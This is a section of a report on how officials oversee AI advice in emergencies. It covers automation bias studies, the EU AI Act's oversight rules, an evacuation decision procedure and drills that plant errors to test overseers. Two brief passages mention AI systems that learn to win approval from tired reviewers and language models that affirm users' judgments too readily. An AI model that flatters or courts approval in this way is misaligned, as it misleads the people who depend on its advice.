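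*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study from Virginia Tech, also draws on workshops with American emergency managers. It describes AI that optimises evacuation routes, improves hazard forecasts and speeds up public information. Most participants were cautious, and their worries included bias and systems whose decision-making is opaque. Some training sessions had used ChatGPT, which made them more engaging and efficient but left people worried about accuracy and over-reliance. Participants insisted that AI should supplement human judgment when lives are at stake. The published summary does not give the number of participants or explain how the organisers chose them, so it is unclear how widely emergency managers share these views.

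### What managers say and what people do

Managers in both sets of workshops expected human judgment to guard against bad AI advice, but the experiments give less reason for confidence. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output, and their diagnoses still got much worse when researchers planted errors in it. The airline pilots had strong reasons to be careful, but most of those given only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover.

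Greenberg and Anderson's participants were especially worried that less experienced staff would miss errors. The mammogram experiment partly supports this worry. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most among inexperienced radiologists, but very experienced ones also became much less accurate. An agency will probably catch more errors if a veteran planner checks the AI's output instead of a new recruit, but it can't assume that the veteran will catch most of them.

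Having a person make the final decision may also limit AI's influence less than managers expect. Just over half of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI agent's, although the agent had influenced most of the technical choices behind it. A manager who sincerely reports using AI only as a supplement could be underestimating its influence in the same way.

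The managers' caution could equally lead them to reject good advice. West Point cadets rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and most of the British medical practices with an AI stethoscope ended up using it rarely or not at all. A manager who says AI must never replace human judgment might over-rely on it, ignore it, or do both at different times. The opinions managers gave in the workshops are weak evidence of what they would do, because the workshops did not give anyone a wrong forecast and record how they responded.

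### Limits of investigations and workshops

Investigators study disasters, so their reports do not show how often the same arrangements work. Los Angeles County says it sent dozens of wireless alerts without incident during the January fires. Single controllers had worked at night in Zurich for years without a collision. Nobody can calculate how much a second controller or a second approval reduces the risk without counting these successes, although they don't make the arrangements safe. Data on near misses would also help, but most near misses never lead to a public report.

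Knowing how an event ended also changes how people judge it. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people descriptions of historical events and found that those who learned the outcome rated it as having been more likely. They were largely unaware of this influence. The report of the 12:55 a.m. house fire reached the commanders among many others, most of which pointed east, but in hindsight it looks like an obvious warning about west Altadena. Citygate tried to avoid this bias by judging the commanders on what they could have known at the time, though this approach risks excusing them for not looking.

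Investigators also work within a scope that someone else sets. Citygate worked for the county at the request of the fire department whose decisions it was reviewing, although it checked recollections against records. McChrystal Group described its 2025 review as a learning tool and not an investigation. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* pointed out that the review left out the mistaken countywide alert. The county replied that Garcia's report had already dealt with the alert, but that report had suggested that McChrystal Group look into it further. According to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, the state auditor and the governor's office are still reviewing the fires, and the state attorney general is investigating the county's response.

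The workshops have a similar weakness. Aspen Digital ran them for an initiative that aims to spread useful AI in emergency management, and asked participants, among other things, which uses of AI would have the most impact. People who agree to discuss that may be keener on AI than their colleagues, or more worried about it. The first workshops also covered only 14 jurisdictions, so a single one changes any percentage by about seven points. The results are a good guide to which AI tools managers might ask a supplier to build, but they are poor evidence of how many managers would overrule those tools during a fire.

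## Designing and testing the overseer's role

Emergency managers want a person to make the final decision when AI gives advice, and the European Union legally requires this for some AI systems. But appointing an overseer is much easier than making sure that the overseer catches errors. A town has to design the job around people's abilities and then test how well overseers perform it.

### What European law requires

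Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems classed as high-risk to build them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Act also covers automation bias, requiring that overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically.

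The Act gives few technical details. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. According to a legal summary in the report, the supplier chooses the oversight measures. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

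Knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it, as the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan showed. A supplier might try to satisfy the awareness clause with a warning in the manual, but this would probably change very little.

It is unclear whether Article 14 would cover AI advice on evacuation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. One high-risk purpose is deciding where to send emergency services. Three of the Commission's examples closely resemble the wildfire case.

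| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Models how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk |
| Interprets weather data before a likely emergency, to help commanders position crews | Exempt, because the work is preparatory |

None of the examples is a system that recommends evacuation orders. A system that only estimated a 30% risk would probably count as forecasting. One that also recommended where to send evacuation crews would probably be high-risk. The supplier could not avoid that classification by splitting the system into two linked programs, because the Commission would assess them together.

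The Commission also states that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a human reviewer. However, the examples leave the boundary between exempt and high-risk systems unclear. The preparatory system is exempt partly because analysts and a commander will confirm its suggestions, yet people also make the final decision with the high-risk dispatch system.

High-risk systems of this kind don't have to comply until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it took effect six days before then, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it dealt with quality management.

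Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A European fire service could therefore use an older system for years before Article 14 applied to it. The Act does not impose Article 14's duties on an American county.

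### What an overseer needs

The Dagstuhl seminar also produced a framework for designing oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, an official who carefully reviews every forecast is an effective overseer only if the reviews make residents safer.

The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. For a wildfire system, the official checking today's forecast would provide real-time oversight. An analyst who compared a season's forecasts with what happened, and could have the model retrained, would provide systemic oversight. A compliance officer would check that the town and its supplier met their legal and contractual duties.

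The analyst is worth having because some faults show up only across many cases. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores without realising that the software was broken, and hospital staff did not discover how poorly their sepsis model worked. An emergency agency with one employee can't fill all three roles, but a state agency could analyse forecasts for dozens of towns.

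Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs to act. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and the intervention must still be feasible. For example, an official with full authority to order an evacuation can't get everyone out in time if the fire is an hour away when she learns of it and the town needs three hours to drive out.

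The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. These exercises tested whether the template was usable but did not test whether it prevented harm.

An overseer also needs an employer who wants errors caught. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help job seekers should get. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An official who expects to be punished for ordering a needless evacuation is in a similar position, even if the county code gives them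 the authority to decide.

Over time, using AI may also erode the skills that oversight requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice doing it themselves, so they are less prepared when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The colonoscopy study gives this idea some support.

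Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They wrote about AI agents that carry out long sequences of actions. People who supervise these agents all day have more skill to lose than an official who orders a handful of evacuations in a career. The official's main problem is too little practice to begin with. The recommendations apply better to analysts who used to forecast fires every day and now mostly approve the AI's forecasts.

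They also warn that if a supplier treats users' approval as a sign of success and retrains the system on it, the system may become better at winning approval from tired people. A town can avoid this by requiring the supplier to judge forecasts on whether the fire arrived.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between people, including colleagues, developers and those the decision affects. A professional who gets a confident answer from an AI system may stop asking colleagues, who are more likely to disagree. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. The essay is theoretical, but it fits well with past emergencies in Altadena, Hawaii and Überlingen, where somebody had information that the decision maker lacked.

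*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight consists either of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of concepts and frameworks. The proposals above are mostly concepts and frameworks, so they are better at identifying what could go wrong than at showing which remedy works.

### A procedure for the fire

A town could combine these proposals with the experimental evidence in a six-step procedure, though nobody has tested the steps together. Suppose the AI's noon forecast is 3% instead of 30%, and the official is worried about the smoke.

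| Step | For this fire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a threshold beforehand | Evacuate if the risk is above 5% | Strong in theory, no trials with evacuation officials |
| Record one's own estimate first | The official writes down 20% | Mixed |
| Show the AI's probability, the base rate and its track record | 3%, with 5 of the last 100 fires reaching the town | Promising but limited |
| Send disagreements to someone with separate information | The crew chief on the ridge estimates 4% | Good for separate judging, indirect for separate information |
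| Set a deadline and a default action | Decide by 12:53 | Theory and incident reports only |
| Prepare a way to cancel the order | The message is written and approved in advance | Incident reports only |

If the town agrees on a probability threshold in advance, the official doesn't have to weigh lives against lost income while the fire is burning. The official then needs only the AI's probability estimate, not its recommendation.

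The town has to define the danger too, including whether embers count as the fire "reaching the town". A single threshold won't suit every day, because evacuating is riskier when a main road is closed or a hospital is full. Planners should agree on a few adjustments for such days.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice reduced over-reliance in some experiments. In the heartbeat trial it gave no overall benefit and may have lowered accuracy after the AI failed. The better reason for officials to write down their own estimates is that the records can reveal a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI. Writing an estimate takes a minute, so an official with only minutes left to act should skip it.

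People handle base rates better as counts than as percentages, so the official should see "5 of the last 100 fires" rather than "5%". They should use the base rate to check the AI's forecast, not as further evidence. A well-calibrated forecast already accounts for the base rate, so moving a 3% forecast towards the 5% base rate would count it twice.

In one study, people made better decisions when they saw how an AI had performed on similar past cases, and confidence ratings helped doctors in another. But the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities became no more accurate on average. The screen should also give the time of the last good observation, so that an outdated forecast doesn't look current.

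**The third opinion.** The official's estimate and the AI's fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, so the official radios the crew chief, who has seen neither. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, a similar procedure beat ordinary AI advice overall, but not in the cases where the AI was wrong. They did not test a judge who had separate information, and the argument for using one comes from theory and from the child-welfare staff.

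A majority vote would favour waiting, because two of the three estimates are below 5%. The average of 3%, 20% and 4% is 9%, which favours evacuating. But the average is only a starting point. If the chief can see that the worrying smoke comes from another fire, the official's 20% should fall.

This step does nothing when the official and the AI make the same mistake, so the official should call the ridge if there is time, even when the AI agrees that it is safe to wait.

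The official has to decide by 12:53 to allow for a delay like Altadena's in sending the alert. Without a default, a distracted official ends up waiting without having chosen to. The town could instead require a deputy to issue the order at 12:53 if the official hasn't decided and the latest estimate is above the threshold.

If the forecast is missing or out of date, the deputy could fall back on the base rate. Here the base rate is exactly 5%, so the decision would have to depend on the official's own estimate. A default is also risky because an official who knows that the deputy will act may stop checking.

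To avoid a delay like Hawaii's, a town should write the cancellation message in advance, decide who can approve it, and make sure it reaches everyone who received the order. It should also tell people already on the road whether to turn back.

The rule for cancelling an evacuation should be stricter than the rule for ordering one. Suppose the town evacuates when the forecast is above 5% but cancels only after two forecasts in a row below 2%. If the forecasts run 4%, 7%, 3% and 8%, it issues one order and keeps it in force. The 2% figure is only an example, and a town would have to choose its own by weighing the burden of keeping people away against the danger of sending them back too soon.

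### Reliance drills

A town can test whether its officials catch AI errors by deliberately adding errors to the advice they receive. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose such tests in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Using healthcare as their example, they argue that these drills should become a standard part of risk management.

Airport security has long used a similar method. The EDPS describes software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The method works during real shifts because a screener who reacts to a fictional knife loses only a little time.

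An official in a drill might order a real evacuation in response to a fictional fire, and Hawaii's false alert began as a drill. Evacuation drills should therefore use recorded or invented fires on a separate system that can't reach the public alert network. Every message should be marked as an exercise, and someone outside the drill should have the authority to stop it if a real fire starts. Participants can know they are in a drill without knowing which advice is wrong.

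The drill should score right and wrong advice separately. Suppose two officials each receive 100 recommendations to wait, of which 10 are wrong.

| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right advice rejected | 9 of 90 | 36 of 90 |

If the drill counted only the errors caught, the second official would look better, having caught three more errors, but this official also caused 27 more needless evacuations. If an evacuation does one unit of harm and a missed fire does 20, each caught error prevents a net 19 units. The three extra catches therefore prevent 57 units of harm and the needless evacuations add 27, so the second official is better at handling advice to wait. If the same figures described advice to evacuate, the second official would avoid three more needless evacuations but leave residents in place during 27 more real fires.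 Drills therefore need separate scores for each kind of advice.

The drill also has to include fires that officials judge without AI, to separate over-reliance from mistakes they would have made anyway. These fires have to be chosen at random so that they are no easier than the others.

### How much a drill can reveal

Suppose an official catches 10 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the official's catch rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. The result fits an official who misses most errors and one who catches most of them. With a true rate near 50%, the margin of error for n planted errors is approximately

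1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

With 100 errors, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, a town would need about 93 planted errors before the training and another 93 after it.

The errors also have to be fairly rare, because people catch a larger share of them when they are common. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a test with 20 errors needs 200 cases. At ten minutes each, those cases would take one official about 33 hours, and the result would still be very imprecise.

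Counties could pool their results. If 20 officials each faced ten planted errors, there would be 200 results, but an official who misses one error is more likely to miss another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same official, the 200 would provide about as much information as 105 independent results. That would be enough to compare two screen designs if the difference is large, but far too little to rank the officials, so a drill is more useful to an individual as practice than as an exam.

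There are other objections to drills. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. People may also learn to pass the test without improving at the real task, for example by spotting the kinds of mistakes that exercise writers tend to invent. Repeated drills could also make officials suspicious of good advice. Scoring how they respond to correct advice would reveal this during the drill, but the suspicion might last into the next real fire.

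A drill also can't include an error nobody has thought of. The first planted errors should come from real failures, such as an old satellite image, a closed bridge marked as open, or a forecast that leaves out embers. Drills are still worth running, because without them a town has only its officials' own opinion of how carefully they check.

### Whether the law should require an overseer

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people often can't do what oversight policies expect of them. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use the algorithm.

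The EDPS illustrates this danger with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its suppliers assumed that doctors would catch the mistakes, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can become scapegoats for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

A veto can also do harm when the AI gives good advice, as it did with most of the bail judges. A law that gives every overseer a veto protects people from some of the AI's errors but exposes them to more errors by the overseer.

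Defenders of human oversight reply that somebody must answer for the decision, and residents can question an official or vote them out of office. That is a good reason to have a named person in charge, but it doesn't show that this person will decide better. Judges facing re-election followed a tool's advice to detain more often, without any clear improvement in results. An official can also be accountable for approving the system and its threshold without reconsidering every forecast.

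A second defence of human oversight is that people can cope with conditions that are new to the AI. The evidence is mixed. The child-welfare staff had outside information and often corrected scores that were far too low. The doctors listening to heartbeats had no such information and were poor at compensating for the AI's failure. An overseer is a better safeguard in unfamiliar conditions if they have some information from outside the system.

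People can also consider values that the AI's target leaves out. A model trained to predict whether a fire will reach the town doesn't account for the strain of moving frail residents or the loss of trust after a false alarm. This is a strong argument for letting people set the threshold, but a weaker one for letting them veto each forecast, because people under pressure may apply other values. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

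The critics are right that the law shouldn't treat the presence of an overseer as proof of safety. Their case for limiting vetoes is strongest for decisions like bail, where a tool has a long record and outsiders can compare it with the people who overrule it. No AI system has a comparable record on evacuation orders, and the official may have decisive information that the system lacks. Requiring a human decision on evacuations is sensible for now, provided the agency must also show how well its officials catch errors.

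### Automatic, human and joint decisions

Automatic action is best supported when there are only seconds to act and the machine measures the danger directly, as with aircraft collision warnings. Software can also safely block some obvious mistakes, such as an alert with no target area, until a person confirms it. Neither example supports letting an AI system order a town's evacuation on its own, because a wildfire usually leaves time for a phone call and the forecast depends on much more than a direct measurement.

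A person should decide without the AI's forecast when they have a specific reason to distrust it, such as a known fault, an old satellite image or a type of fire the system hasn't been tested on. The person may still judge badly, but the AI's usual accuracy is no longer evidence that it is right. People should also choose the threshold themselves, since a forecast can't determine how much disruption is worth accepting to save a life.

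The case for joint decisions is strongest when the person has separate information and enough time to use it. The Swedish mammogram trial shows that people and AI can work well together when the AI helps direct human attention. Radiologists in the trial still read every image. When an AI has a better record than the overseer and both see the same evidence, the overseer should usually intervene only in response to new facts.

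An official with a 3% forecast and a radio link to the ridge has good reason to make a joint decision. If the radio fails and the official has only the satellite image the AI has already used, the official's review of that image adds very little.
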